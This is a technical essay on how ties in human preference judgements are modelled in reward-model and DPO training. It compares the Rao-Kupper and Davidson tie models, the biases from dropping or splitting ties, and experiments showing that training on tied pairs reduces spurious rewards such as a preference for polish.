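P(A wins) = σ(d/2)², P(tie) = 2·σ(d/2)·σ(−d/2), P(B wins) = σ(−d/2)²

These are the probabilities for a judge who looks at the pair twice, independently, with half the margin each time, and declares a tie if the two looks favor different items. A Rao-Kupper judge instead declares a tie when the difference they see is too small.

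### How quickly ties disappear

The Rao-Kupper model with ν = 3 and the Davidson model with ν = 1 give the same probability of a tie when two responses are equally good, but their predictions diverge as the margin between the responses grows.

| Margin d | Rao-Kupper: A wins / tie / B wins | Davidson: A wins / tie / B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 / 0.500 / 0.250 | 0.250 / 0.500 / 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.475 / 0.415 / 0.109 | 0.388 / 0.470 / 0.142 |
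| 2 | 0.711 / 0.246 / 0.043 | 0.534 / 0.393 / 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.948 / 0.046 / 0.006 | 0.776 / 0.210 / 0.014 |
| 8 | 0.999 / 0.001 / 0.000 | 0.964 / 0.035 / 0.000 |

At a margin of 4, Davidson's model still gives a tie a probability of more than one fifth, between four and five times the probability in the Rao-Kupper model.

In the Rao-Kupper model, the tie probability shrinks in proportion to e^(−d) when the margin d is large. A tie requires enough noise to cancel almost the whole margin, and the tail of the logistic distribution falls off at that rate. An upset, in which the weaker response wins, requires only slightly more noise, so its probability shrinks at the same rate. With ν = 3, a tie is at most eight times as likely as an upset.

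In Davidson's model, as the margin d grows, the probability of a tie falls only in proportion to e^(−d/2), while the probability of an upset falls in proportion to e^(−d). This is because a tie needs one of the two looks to go wrong and an upset needs both. There are about 15 ties for each upset at a margin of 4 and 109 at a margin of 8. Data on lopsided pairs could therefore distinguish the models, if there were enough votes to count the upsets.

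The table does not show that Davidson's model always predicts many more ties in practice, because developers infer margins from votes, and the two models give different margins for the same votes. Suppose A wins 90 percent of the judgements on some pair. With the same values of ν, the two models predict similar tie rates but give very different reward margins. The Rao-Kupper model gives a margin of 3.3, with 8.8 percent ties and 1.2 percent upsets, while Davidson's gives a margin of 5.8, with 9.7 percent ties and 0.3 percent upsets.

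The models also differ on when a tie is the most likely outcome. Chen and colleagues use both models to label each pair with its most likely outcome. With their values of ν, the label is a tie when the margin is below 0.85 under Rao and Kupper's model and below 1.39 under Davidson's. Three responses with rewards spaced 0.8 apart therefore reproduce Luce's puzzle, because under both models each neighbouring pair is labelled a tie, while the first and last are labelled as having a winner.

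### What a tied pair does during training

Developers fit both tie models in the same way as Bradley-Terry, with ties among the recorded answers. The force that one answer exerts on a pair's margin is the derivative of the logarithm of that answer's probability with respect to d. A positive force widens the margin in A's favour and a negative one narrows it. Chen and colleagues work out these forces for versions of DPO that use each model. For a win by A they are

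Rao-Kupper: σ(α − d)

Davidson with ν = 1: σ(−d/2)

and for a tie,

Rao-Kupper: σ(α − d) − σ(α + d)

Davidson with ν = 1: −½ · tanh(d/4)

| Margin d | Win, Rao-Kupper | Win, Davidson | Tie, Rao-Kupper | Tie, Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.38 | −0.37 | −0.12 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.27 | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.12 | −0.94 | −0.38 |

In both models, training on a tied pair moves the reward margin towards zero, and the gradient is zero when the margin is zero. In DPO, a zero margin means that the policy has the same odds between the two responses as the reference policy, so labelling the two greetings as a tie trains the policy to keep those odds.

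The Rao-Kupper pull is about three times as strong as Davidson's when the margin is near zero and twice as strong at large margins, where the pulls approach 1 and ½ respectively. These limits come from the exponents in the previous comparison. Rao-Kupper's tie probability shrinks like e^(−d) at large margins, so its logarithm falls by 1 for each unit of margin. Davidson's shrinks like e^(−d/2), so its logarithm falls by ½. A tie between unequal responses therefore produces a stronger pull in the model that makes it less probable.

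This matters when annotators are careless. Suppose one clicks "tie" on a pair with an obvious winner and a margin of 4. Balancing that bad tie takes about 18 correct answers at the same margin under the Rao-Kupper model, but only about three under Davidson's. A developer who distrusts the tie button therefore has some reason to prefer Davidson's model. If annotators use the button carefully, the developer gets more out of each tie with the Rao-Kupper model. Experiments would be needed to tell whether either choice improves the trained policy.

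### One ν for every judge and prompt

Both models are usually written with a single ν. In the Rao-Kupper model, this means that everyone needs the same perceived difference before naming a winner, on every prompt and at every level of quality. Luce's theory instead lets the just noticeable difference vary as a function of utility. The constant threshold does have a precedent in psychophysics. Under Weber's law, the just noticeable difference is proportional to the size of the stimulus, so two stimuli must differ by a fixed ratio to be told apart, and a fixed difference in reward is also a fixed ratio of strengths.

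The assumption that all annotators share a threshold is harder to believe, because some people will use a tie button freely and others will almost never touch it. Suppose half of the judges have ν = 1.5 and half have ν = 9. Equally good responses tie 20 percent of the time in the first group and 80 percent in the second, so half of the pooled judgments are ties, just as if everyone had ν = 3. But at a margin of 4, 7.7 percent of the pooled judgments are ties, instead of the 4.6 percent expected if everyone had ν = 3. Mixing thresholds therefore produces more ties on lopsided pairs, as Davidson's model does compared with Rao and Kupper's. If Davidson's model fits a dataset better, the reason may just be that the annotators had different thresholds.

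Using the same threshold for every annotator also involves an ethical assumption. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* points out that just noticeable differences can serve as a common unit for comparing utility between people. Giving every annotator the same α comes close to using them this way, because it treats the smallest difference that one person will act on as equal in value to the smallest that another will act on. Developers who choose one ν for convenience have probably not considered whether they accept this assumption.

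Even for a single judge, ν does not measure indifference alone. It reflects the ratio of the threshold to the noise, because the unit of reward depends on the noise. Suppose the threshold makes two ordinary retirement toasts of equal merit tie half the time. The shipping forecast has a much larger dispersion. If judges apply the same threshold to it, it ties with an equally good ordinary toast only a quarter of the time, because the perceived difference is less often small enough to fall within the threshold. A model with equal dispersions and a lower threshold for that pair would fit the lower tie rate just as well.

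Weng tested the simple assumptions on real judgements by fitting the Glenn-David model to twelve colour experiments, with 97 judgements on each pair, and to four consumer tests from General Foods. He used a test that would reject a correct model one time in ten. The Gaussian version passed in six of the colour experiments and three of the food tests. It therefore failed seven times out of sixteen, when a correct model would be expected to fail once or twice. The test covers the whole model, so the failures may be due to the assumption of equal dispersions or to that of a single threshold. Weng also tried a different shape for the noise, which did slightly worse.

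Yan proves that neither tie model has a proper best fit unless the data include at least one tie. With forced-choice data, which has no ties, the estimate of ν goes to the value at which the model becomes Bradley-Terry, whatever the judges felt. In Yan's analysis of the 2008 American football season, which had one tied game, the estimated tie parameter was 1.001 for Rao and Kupper's model (ν) and 0.002 for Davidson's (θ, which equals 2ν). The two models gave nearly identical team strengths.

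Chen and colleagues did not estimate ν because they knew of no substantial preference dataset with annotated ties. They fixed it at the values that make equally good responses tie half the time and left tuning for later. *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (2025) suggests borrowing the parameter from related data that record ties when information about them is incomplete. It also argues against Davidson's practice of estimating all the parameters together, and recommends fitting the strengths first, then holding them fixed while fitting the propensity to draw. For language models, a developer might estimate ν on a small batch of comparisons that allow ties and use it for a larger forced-choice set, but only if the two sets have similar prompts and annotators.

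Each annotator could have their own ν, which is realistic when each one labels hundreds of pairs, or the reward model could predict a ν for each prompt alongside the scores. But the fitted ν is hard to interpret. In the immigration question, half the judges have a margin of +4 and half a margin of −4. If they all have a Rao-Kupper threshold with ν = 3, each response wins 47.7 percent of the votes and 4.6 percent are ties. A model with ν fixed at 3 and one reward per response fits a margin of zero and wrongly predicts 50 percent ties. If ν can vary by prompt, the model fits the votes perfectly with ν = 1.10. That value implies that the judges can detect tiny differences in quality and find the two responses equally good. In fact, every judge sees a large difference, and they disagree about which response is better.

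## What happens to the learned reward when ties are dropped, forced or split?

Most datasets for training language models contain no ties, either because the judges had no tie option or because the developers later discarded the ties or converted them into a form a Bradley-Terry model can use. Each practice changes the margin the reward model learns. Whether that change is an error depends on which tie model describes the judges.

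### What developers do with near-equal pairs

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had annotators grade how much better the chosen response was, and the training loss required a wider margin between the two scores when the grade was higher. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta then removed this margin, because it helped less as the data grew, and filtered out pairs with similar responses. Annotators still chose from four grades, according to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Meta merged "significantly better" with "better" and discarded pairs graded "slightly better" or "marginally better".

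Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models, uses a variant of the half vote that Christiano and colleagues gave each side in 2017. Its online rating system counts a draw as both a win and a loss (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*). This moves the ratings twice as far as counting it as half a win for each model would.

Among open datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 record seven grades, from −3 to +3, so a judge can answer zero. Others, including a widely used set of 80,000 pairs from Skywork, keep only a chosen and a rejected response. To use the strength of the preferences in the Skywork set, the company INF Tech had to ask GPT-4o how much better each chosen response was, as *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes.

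### How common ties are

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, counted ties in Chatbot Arena for pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes. The median tie rate was 11.4 percent, and a tenth of the pairs had rates above 22.9 percent. The median was 21.1 percent for closely matched pairs, in which each model's share of the decisive votes was within ten points of even. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) reports ties in 14 to 18 percent of 13,952 human comparisons of arguments, depending on whether people were judging logic, rhetoric or dialectic.

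Tang and colleagues find far more draws, 30 to 40 percent of the votes in three arena datasets. Part of the difference may come from how draws are defined, since some arena sites also have a "both bad" button, and researchers can count those votes as draws or leave them out.

Language models that act as judges vary much more than people do in how often they call ties. In the argument study, Mistral-7B called up to 92 percent of pairs ties under one style of prompt. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, used two larger models to identify ties among more than 160,000 pairs in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Llama 3 70B identified only 847 and Qwen2 72B only 3,553.

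Researchers also disagree about what makes a tie likely. Lee found that ties become more common as two models' win rates approach each other, with a correlation of −0.575 between tie rate and margin. Tang and colleagues found almost no relation between ties and the gap in the models' ratings. In their data, ties were 37 percent more likely on the prompts that GPT-4.1 rated easiest, and 35 percent more likely on those it rated least subjective. Ignoring ties when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes by 0.5 to 3 percent on average, depending on the rating system.

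That is a good reason to ignore draws when ranking models, but not when training a reward model, which scores individual responses. If two models both answer an easy question correctly, the tie is weak evidence about which model is better overall but direct evidence that the two answers deserve about the same reward.

### The bias under the Rao-Kupper model

If the Rao-Kupper model with ν = 3 describes the judges and the true margin is 1, dropping the ties raises the fitted margin to 1.47, as in the earlier example. Splitting the ties gives each response half of the 41.5 percent, which brings A's share to 68.3 percent and the fitted margin to 0.77. Settling each tie with a coin flip leads to the same 0.77, because a flip is worth half a vote on average, but it makes the estimate noisier. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove more generally that labels with the same average lead to the same ideal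 reward model, but that finer labels reduce a standard measure of how easily a model can fit noise.

Liu, Ge and Zhu derive the second figure for any margin. Write x for e^d. Under the Rao-Kupper model, the chances of a win for A, a win for B and a tie are in the proportions

νx² + x, x + ν and (ν² − 1)x

Adding half of the last term to each of the first two makes the odds in A's favour

[2νx² + (1 + ν²)x] / [2ν + (1 + ν²)x]

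The logarithm of these odds is the margin that a Bradley-Terry model learns, and rearranging it gives their theorem:

fitted margin = d + log[(2ν + (1 + ν²)e^(−d)) / (1 + ν² + 2νe^(−d))]

For ν = 3 and d = 1, the second term is log(9.68/12.21), or −0.23, which reduces a margin of 1 to 0.77. The second term always has the opposite sign to d, so splitting ties shrinks every margin. Its size never exceeds log((1 + ν²)/(2ν)), which is 0.22 for ν = 2, 0.51 for ν = 3 and 0.96 for ν = 5. An error of this size can still matter, because most margins are small. Liu, Ge and Zhu cite earlier work that trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and found average margins between −0.6 and 2.94 for 84 percent of the pairs.

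Dropping ties has the opposite effect. It adds log((1 + νx)/(x + ν)) to a positive margin, and this amount grows with the margin towards the threshold α, which is 1.10 when ν = 3. The fitted margin is always between one and two times the true margin. Meta also discarded weak preferences for Llama 3, which amounts to dropping ties with a higher threshold. If developers keep only the answers where judges perceived a difference above 3, a true margin of 1 becomes a fitted margin of 1.89.

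### Do judges really toss a coin?

The theorem relies on Liu, Ge and Zhu's assumption that a judge who would have declared a tie picks either response with equal probability when forced to choose. But in Rao and Kupper's account, this judge perceives a difference too small to report. If the judge follows that impression when forced, the response with the higher latent utility always wins, so the vote share is exactly σ(d) and the Bradley-Terry model recovers the true margin of 1. Forced choice would then be the best of the simple practices.

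Developers could check this by letting judges declare ties and then making them choose between the tied responses. In the example, judges would choose A in 62 percent of these forced choices if they follow their slight impressions, and in 50 percent if they choose at random.

How people choose when forced also explains an apparent conflict between the two papers. Liu, Pan and colleagues treat half votes as unbiased, provided that the average label equals the share of the population that prefers A. If people toss coins when forced, both figures are 68.3 percent, so half votes give the right vote share, though not the right Rao-Kupper margin. If people follow their impressions, the population share is 73.1 percent, and half votes understate it.

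Liu, Ge and Zhu also propose a correction for datasets without ties. At each training step, it treats the model's current margin as the shrunken one, solves the theorem for the true margin, and puts the result into the Bradley-Terry loss. As described, this seems to shrink the model's margin further instead of restoring it. Training fits the margin in the loss to the votes, which correspond to a margin of 0.77. The corrected margin therefore settles at 0.77 and the model's own margin at 0.58. To recover the true margin of 1, one would have to shrink the model's margin before putting it into the loss, or train an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and solve the theorem once at the end.

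The method still beat ordinary DPO in their tests. With ν = 5, a model with 160 million parameters correctly predicted 60.4 percent of held-out preferences, compared with 53.3 percent under ordinary DPO. A model with 2.8 billion parameters won 54 to 56 percent of comparisons, excluding ties, with other language models as judges. However, ν = 5 implies that equally good responses tie two thirds of the time, and the two labelling models found ties in only 0.5 and 2.2 percent of this dataset, so the gains probably have some other cause, perhaps the smaller margins.

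### The bias under Davidson's model

If Davidson's model describes the judges, dropping ties leaves the margin unchanged, because of the choice axiom. Splitting ties does change it. With ν = 1, A's share after the split is

σ(d/2)² + σ(d/2)·σ(−d/2) = σ(d/2)

because σ(d/2) and σ(−d/2) add up to 1. The fitted margin is exactly d/2. For the judge who looks at the pair twice, a coin flip amounts to trusting one of the two looks at random, and each look sees half of the margin.

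Halving every margin is harmless if developers also halve the KL penalty coefficient β, because the optimisation pressure on each pair depends only on the ratio of its margin d to β. They would probably do this without knowing about the bias, since they choose β by trying several values and comparing the results.

| True margin | Rao-Kupper, ties dropped | Rao-Kupper, ties split | Davidson, ties dropped | Davidson, ties split |
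|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.47 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.80 | 1.61 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 5.05 | 3.51 | 4 | 2 |

No single β can correct the Rao-Kupper errors exactly. Dropping ties multiplies a margin of 0.5 by 1.49 but a margin of 4 by only 1.26, so the policy would give too much weight to small differences relative to large ones. Splitting ties would give them too little.

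These figures assume that equally good responses tie half the time, which is more than people usually report. Call that tie rate q. For small margins, the formulas reduce to simple multipliers:

| Practice | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 1 + q | 1 |
| Split ties | 1 − q² | 1 − q |

Lee's figure of 21 percent for closely matched models is a rough guide to q. At that value, under Rao-Kupper, dropping ties inflates small margins by 21 percent, while splitting them shrinks those margins by only 4 percent. Under Davidson, dropping ties leaves small margins unchanged, while splitting them shrinks those margins by 21 percent.

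In both models, splitting gives 1 − q times the margin that dropping gives. Consistent with this, a model's lead over an even vote at the tenth percentile in Lee's data was 13.3 points with ties dropped and 10.5 points with ties counted as half votes, a reduction of 21 percent. This reduction follows from arithmetic whichever model is true, so it cannot show which lead is correct.

At this tie rate, retuning β removes most of the error. If developers choose β to suit small margins, a margin of 4 is still off by less than 10 percent under either model. Differences in tie rates between prompts, which the results of Tang and colleagues suggest exist, are a larger risk because the same β applies to every prompt. Suppose ties are dropped under Rao-Kupper, and equally good responses tie half the time on easy prompts and a tenth of the time on hard ones. Small margins then grow by 50 percent on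 easy prompts and 10 percent on hard ones.

### How data could tell the two models apart

Under each model, one ratio is the same for every pair of responses. Under Rao-Kupper, it is the tie rate divided by the product of the two win rates, which equals ν² − 1. Under Davidson, it is the tie rate divided by the square root of that product, which equals 2ν. A developer could estimate both ratios on close pairs and check which one stays the same on pairs where one response usually wins.

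For example, suppose equally good responses tie half the time. If A gets 95 percent of the decisive votes on a pair, the Rao-Kupper model predicts ties in 23 percent of all judgements, and Davidson's predicts 30 percent. If A gets 99 percent, the predictions are 7 and 17 percent. A few hundred votes on each of several pairs would be enough to detect differences this large.

One could instead drop the ties and test whether margins add up, as they should under Davidson, but this is much harder because the two models' predictions are so close. If A is 1 better than B and B is 1 better than C under Rao-Kupper, that model predicts that A beats C in 94.3 percent of decisive votes. Davidson's model, matched to the same decisive votes on A against B and B against C, predicts 95.0 percent.

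Existing data are poorly suited to either test, because both need many judgements of the same two responses. Lee found that almost every vote on a given pair of models in Chatbot Arena was for a different prompt. Pooling votes over prompts can also make judges who follow the Rao-Kupper model look as if they follow the Davidson model, just as pooling judges with different thresholds does. A convincing test would have the same judges compare the same pairs repeatedly, or estimate a threshold for each judge.

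### Recording how strong a preference is

Developers can avoid the choice between dropping and splitting by asking for more than a winner. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three common ways to use graded answers:

- **A margin in the loss.** Llama 2's loss was −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m), where m was, for instance, 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better".
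- **A weight on the loss.** The HelpSteer2 team multiplied the ordinary loss by 3, 2 or 1, so a strong preference counts as three weak ones.
- **A soft label.** Apple's researchers turned each grade into a probability, for example 0.95 for the strongest and 0.65 for the weakest.

The weighted loss and the margin term have very different effects when judges disagree. Suppose 55 percent call A significantly better and 45 percent call B significantly better. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit gives a reward difference of 0.20, and so does the weighted loss, because the weights cancel. With Llama 2's margin of 3, the best-fitting difference is 1.55. The margin term therefore turns a narrow majority into a large difference in reward when both sides have strong preferences. Meta's plots showed the scores separating into two clusters, especially with larger margins.

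The weighted loss can reverse a majority. If 55 percent slightly prefer A and 45 percent strongly prefer B, B gets the higher reward. Developers may want this, but they are then deciding whose preferences count for more. Of the three methods, soft labels limit the margin most. If all annotators choose "significantly better", the margin settles at 2.94, the log odds of 0.95, whereas ordinary training would keep increasing it.

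Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers pick all these numbers by hand. They instead learn the thresholds between grades together with the rewards. With three grades and symmetric thresholds, their model is the Rao-Kupper model, and with seven grades it is the same model with more thresholds. Their approach answers a complaint by Liu, Pan and colleagues, who thought Rao-Kupper unsuitable partly because its extra parameters would be hard to tune on finer scales.

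They trained three language models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 and tested each on two benchmarks. The symmetric version had the best average in seven of the twelve combinations. In one direct comparison with a plain Bradley-Terry model, it made fewer mistakes (282 against 433), and their average size was smaller (0.5 against 3.8). The difference in size is weaker evidence of improvement, because the method penalises large thresholds and so tends to keep all rewards small. On held-out pairs, it predicted the exact grade 30 percent of the time and came within one grade 73 percent of the time.

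*When Less Is More* (2025) shows that reducing graded comparisons to plain wins can improve the estimate of the true ranking. Another possible problem with grades is that annotators use them differently, so that one person's "slightly better" is another's "much better".

Asking for comparisons of preferences avoids that problem. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a labeller sees two pairs and decides which has the clearer winner. The loss then pushes the clearer pair's margin above the other pair's current margin. With GPT-4.1 as the labeller and 5,000 preferences, the trained model's responses beat those of ordinary DPO 62 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for a version that used numerical scores as margins. The model trained on comparisons of preferences and ordinary DPO were equally good at predicting which response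 people or models had preferred, at about 63 percent.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks the comparisons within a group, such as one annotator's answers, by strength of preference. The measure of strength can be a stated grade, the time a judge took or the agreement between judges, but the method uses only the order within each group. Each ranking ends with an anchor fixed at zero, so every preferred response must also score above its rival. If a group has only one comparison, the method reduces to Bradley-Terry.

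On MultiPref, using the agreement between the four annotators raised accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry. Using stated preference strength added only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance, and using response time did not help. Agreement is a coarse measure of the vote share, so much of the gain may come from using all four votes, whereas the standard format keeps only the winner.

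Both methods discard ties. Chittepu and colleagues dropped the 7.9 percent of cases in which GPT-4.1 rated two preferences equally strong, although such a rating is evidence that the two margins are about equal. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest treating tied responses as signs of a small difference, which would place them at the bottom of the ranking, next to the anchor.

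## Does training on tied pairs make a better model?

At commonly reported tie rates, discarding ties distorts the reward margins only modestly. The case for keeping ties would be stronger if training on them produced a better language model. Researchers who have tested this disagree, largely because they labelled the tied pairs differently and measured different things.

### Near-ties recorded as wins

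Chen and colleagues tried adding tied pairs to DPO training. For Chinese-to-English translation, they had the model BLOOMZ-mt-7b produce 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a human one. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair. The two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the higher-scoring one still labeled the winner. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind, and a French-to-English set gave about 800 of each.

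The summarisation experiment used human comparisons of summaries, with no ties marked. The researchers first trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on all the pairs with DPO. For each prompt, they then treated the pair with the smallest reward margin as tied. These pairs made up about 15 percent of the data.

In all three tasks, training with plain DPO on the clear pairs alone produced the best model. Adding the tied pairs kept the policy closer to the reference policy but made its translations and summaries worse at nearly every level of KL divergence.

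The policy moved less because half of the translation data was tied, and training on a tie favors keeping the reference odds unchanged. The training curves are consistent with this explanation. Margins on the tied pairs hardly moved, and margins on the clear pairs grew much less than they did without the ties.

If the ties had only shrunk every margin by the same proportion, that would not explain the loss of quality, because a lower β would have made up for the shrinkage and Chen and colleagues compared the models across a range of β. A likely reason for the loss is that two middling translations differ in some of the same ways as a good one and a bad one. Training the model to ignore those differences would weaken what it learns from the clear pairs.

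### Ties as a separate outcome

Chen and colleagues next marked the tied pairs as ties and replaced the Bradley-Terry formula in DPO with the Rao-Kupper model (ν = 3) or Davidson's (ν = 1). Both variants performed about as well as plain DPO on clear pairs, with a lower KL divergence. In the NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper, they also report improving on DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning.

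Some of the benefit may not come from the ties. Chen and colleagues point out that on clear pairs alone, the Rao-Kupper variant is the same as DPO with a fixed offset. At a margin of zero, it weights the gradient by 0.75, compared with 0.5 in plain DPO. Training this variant without ties would show how much the offset contributes. The translation results also depend on BLEURT both for choosing the training pairs and for scoring the finished models.

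The clearest gain was in telling ties from wins. Chen and colleagues tested the models on new translation pairs, half of them clear and half tied, and labelled each pair with its most likely outcome under one of the two tie models. With β at 0.1, the accuracies were:

| Training | Rule for labelling | All pairs | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | Rao-Kupper | 60.1% | 87.1% | 33.1% |
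| DPO, clear and tied pairs | Rao-Kupper | 67.0% | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Rao-Kupper variant, clear and tied pairs | Rao-Kupper | 73.1% | 74.5% | 71.7% |
| DPO, clear pairs only | Davidson | 65.3% | 84.4% | 46.3% |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | Davidson | 71.0% | 59.1% | 82.8% |
| Davidson variant, clear and tied pairs | Davidson | 73.8% | 79.6% | 67.9% |

Calling every pair clear would score at most 50 percent, and plain DPO on clear pairs scored not far above that under the Rao-Kupper rule. The tie-aware variants recognised many more ties but missed more of the clear wins. A stronger KL penalty made the task harder, and with β at 1 the Rao-Kupper variant's accuracy fell to 58.5 percent.

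After training on clear pairs only, plain DPO still strongly favoured one translation or the other in almost every tied pair. Its margins on tied pairs averaged only 0.7 because preferences in opposite directions cancelled out, but their standard deviation was 13.2. A typical tied pair had nearly as large a margin as a typical clear one. Under both the Rao-Kupper and Davidson variants, the margins on tied pairs averaged 0.0, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 2.0 respectively.

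This matters because each margin separately determines how much the policy's odds between two translations differ from the reference odds. At β = 0.1, a margin of 13.2 means training has multiplied the reference odds by e^132, or about 10^57. The tie-aware model's margin of 1.3 multiplies them by e^13, or about 440,000. The tie-aware model is far closer to indifference, but it still greatly changes the odds between equally good translations.

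### Half a vote for each response

Liu, Pan and colleagues kept the Bradley-Terry formula and gave ties a label of one half. This is less noisy than choosing a winner by coin flip, because when the margin is zero, a label of one half produces no gradient, while a coin flip produces a gradient of size ½ in a random direction.

In their experiments, including a certain proportion of tied samples improved the reward models. A model trained only on ties would fit the data best by giving every response to a prompt the same reward, so it also needs some clear wins to learn which responses are better.

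### Rewards for things that merely accompany quality

Reward models often favour long or flattering responses even when these are no better, and half votes can also correct this fault. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) divides the features of a response into causal ones, which determine its quality, and spurious ones, which tend to accompany quality in the training data but do not contribute to it. The paper proves that DPO generally rewards spurious features, and that more data of the same kind does not solve the problem. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026) adds that this can happen even if the training set contains no misspecified preferences.

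For example, suppose judges care about quality and ignore polish. In half of the pairs, the better response is two units higher in quality and the two responses are equally polished. In the other half, the better response is one unit higher in both quality and polish. Judgements of the first half are twice as noisy, so the better response wins the same share of votes, 75 percent, in both halves.

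Now fit a Bradley-Terry reward of a points per unit of quality and b points per unit of polish. A 75 percent vote calls for a margin of 1.10, so the best fit satisfies

2a = 1.10 and a + b = 1.10

which gives a = b = 0.55. The model rewards polish as much as quality, although polish never won a single vote. Collecting a million more comparisons would not help, because they would produce the same two equations.

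The general result has the same form. Moya and colleagues study policies whose log probabilities are weighted sums of features, and they assume that training moves the weights only a little. Let μ be the average difference between winner and loser in each feature, and let Σ be the matrix of average products of those differences. The changes in the weights, θ, then settle where

Σθ = (2/β)μ

Neither μ nor Σ depends on the number of comparisons. A spurious feature can gain weight either because winners have more of it on average, or because it is correlated with a causal feature and takes over some of that feature's weight.

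The theorem holds "generically", meaning for all but a vanishingly small set of values of μ and Σ. The exceptions include the textbook case, in which votes follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the reward model can represent quality exactly. Training on unlimited data then recovers the true weights and gives polish no weight. In the example, equal noise would make the votes on the first kind of pair more lopsided, so the fitted margins would be 2a and a, and b would be zero.

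The danger therefore comes from a mismatch between the votes and the formula. Unequal noise causes the mismatch in the example, and an indifference threshold or a reward model that cannot fully represent quality can also cause one. Real preference data probably have all of these problems, but we cannot tell from the theorem how large the resulting spurious weights will be.

### Why balanced labels shrink those rewards

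Moya and colleagues propose a remedy they call tie training. Developers collect pairs of responses that are equal in quality but differ in other ways, choose the winner of each pair at random, and add these pairs to the ordinary data. The loss stays the same. Including each pair twice, once with each response as the winner, has the same average effect as choosing at random but with less noise.

At first sight, random labels should teach a model nothing. They have an effect because the loss is convex, so it penalises a confident error more than it rewards a confident success. Let m be the margin that the model gives to the more polished response in a tied pair. Averaged over the two labels, the loss is

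−½ log σ(m) − ½ log σ(−m)

This loss equals 0.69 at m = 0 and rises on either side. At m = 1, a label that agrees with the model pushes the margin up by 0.27 and a label that disagrees pushes it down by 0.73, for an average downward push of 0.23. Quality is equal within the pair and contributes nothing to the margin, so the model can reduce the loss only by reducing the reward for polish.

Balanced labels pull the margin m towards zero, much as the tie models do. For small margins the pull is m/4, compared with m/8 for Davidson's model with ν = 1 and 3m/8 for the Rao-Kupper model with ν = 3. Balanced labels are therefore midway between these two, and developers can use them without choosing a tie parameter.

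In the polish example, suppose we add one tied pair for every two ordinary pairs, and the responses in each tied pair differ by one unit of polish. The best-fitting reward for polish drops from 0.55 to 0.21, and the reward for quality rises from 0.55 to 0.62. The reward for quality rises because it now accounts for votes that were previously attributed to polish.

Moya and colleagues also give a formula for the size of the reduction. Let t be the share of ties in the training data, and let k be how many times larger the squared spurious differences are in the ties than in the ordinary pairs. If these differences are equally large in every spurious direction, the spurious weights shrink to at most

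(1 − t) / (1 − t + tk)

of their former size. With k = 5, the limit is 64 percent for a dataset with 10 percent ties and 32 percent for one with 30 percent. The proof needs one further condition, which rules out ties that happen to strengthen the leakage from causal to spurious features.

Training on tied pairs reduces the weight of any feature that differs within them, so developers do not have to know which features are spurious. It does not correct features that never differ within those pairs.

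### The hotel experiment

Moya and colleagues tested the idea by having Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, choose between pairs of invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and suitable amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven other details, such as the age of the building and the size of the lobby, did not affect quality but had a correlation of 0.99 with it in the training data.

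The ordinary training set had 5,000 pairs. In the "informative" ties, the two hotels were almost equally good, but one, chosen at random, had the most impressive values for all seven irrelevant details and the other had the least impressive. In the "uninformative" ties, these details still followed the small difference in quality. When either kind was added, it made up 30 percent of the training pairs.

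| Training data | Test: same correlations | Test: correlations removed | Test: correlations reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With uninformative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Informative ties raised accuracy from 64 to 87 percent when correlations were reversed, without lowering performance on the original task. Extra data cannot explain the whole gain, because adding the same number of uninformative ties helped much less. In separate runs, the first 10 percent of ties added 11.4 points, about half the improvement from making ties half of the data.

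The 87 percent figure overstates how thoroughly the model stopped relying on irrelevant details. When the correlations are reversed, better hotels have almost proportionally worse lobbies, so a small remaining weight on lobbies weakens every correct preference without reversing it. When the correlations are removed, lobbies vary at random, and the same weight can reverse the model's preference between hotels of similar quality. This may be why the model scored only 83 percent on that test, which is probably the better measure of how much it still relied on irrelevant details.

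An experiment with a small neural network supports the claim about unlimited data. Trained without ties, the network stayed near 25 percent accuracy under reversed correlations as the training set grew from 2,000 pairs to 128,000. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, accuracy rose to about 70 percent, but ties helped little when the training set was small.

### Which ties to add

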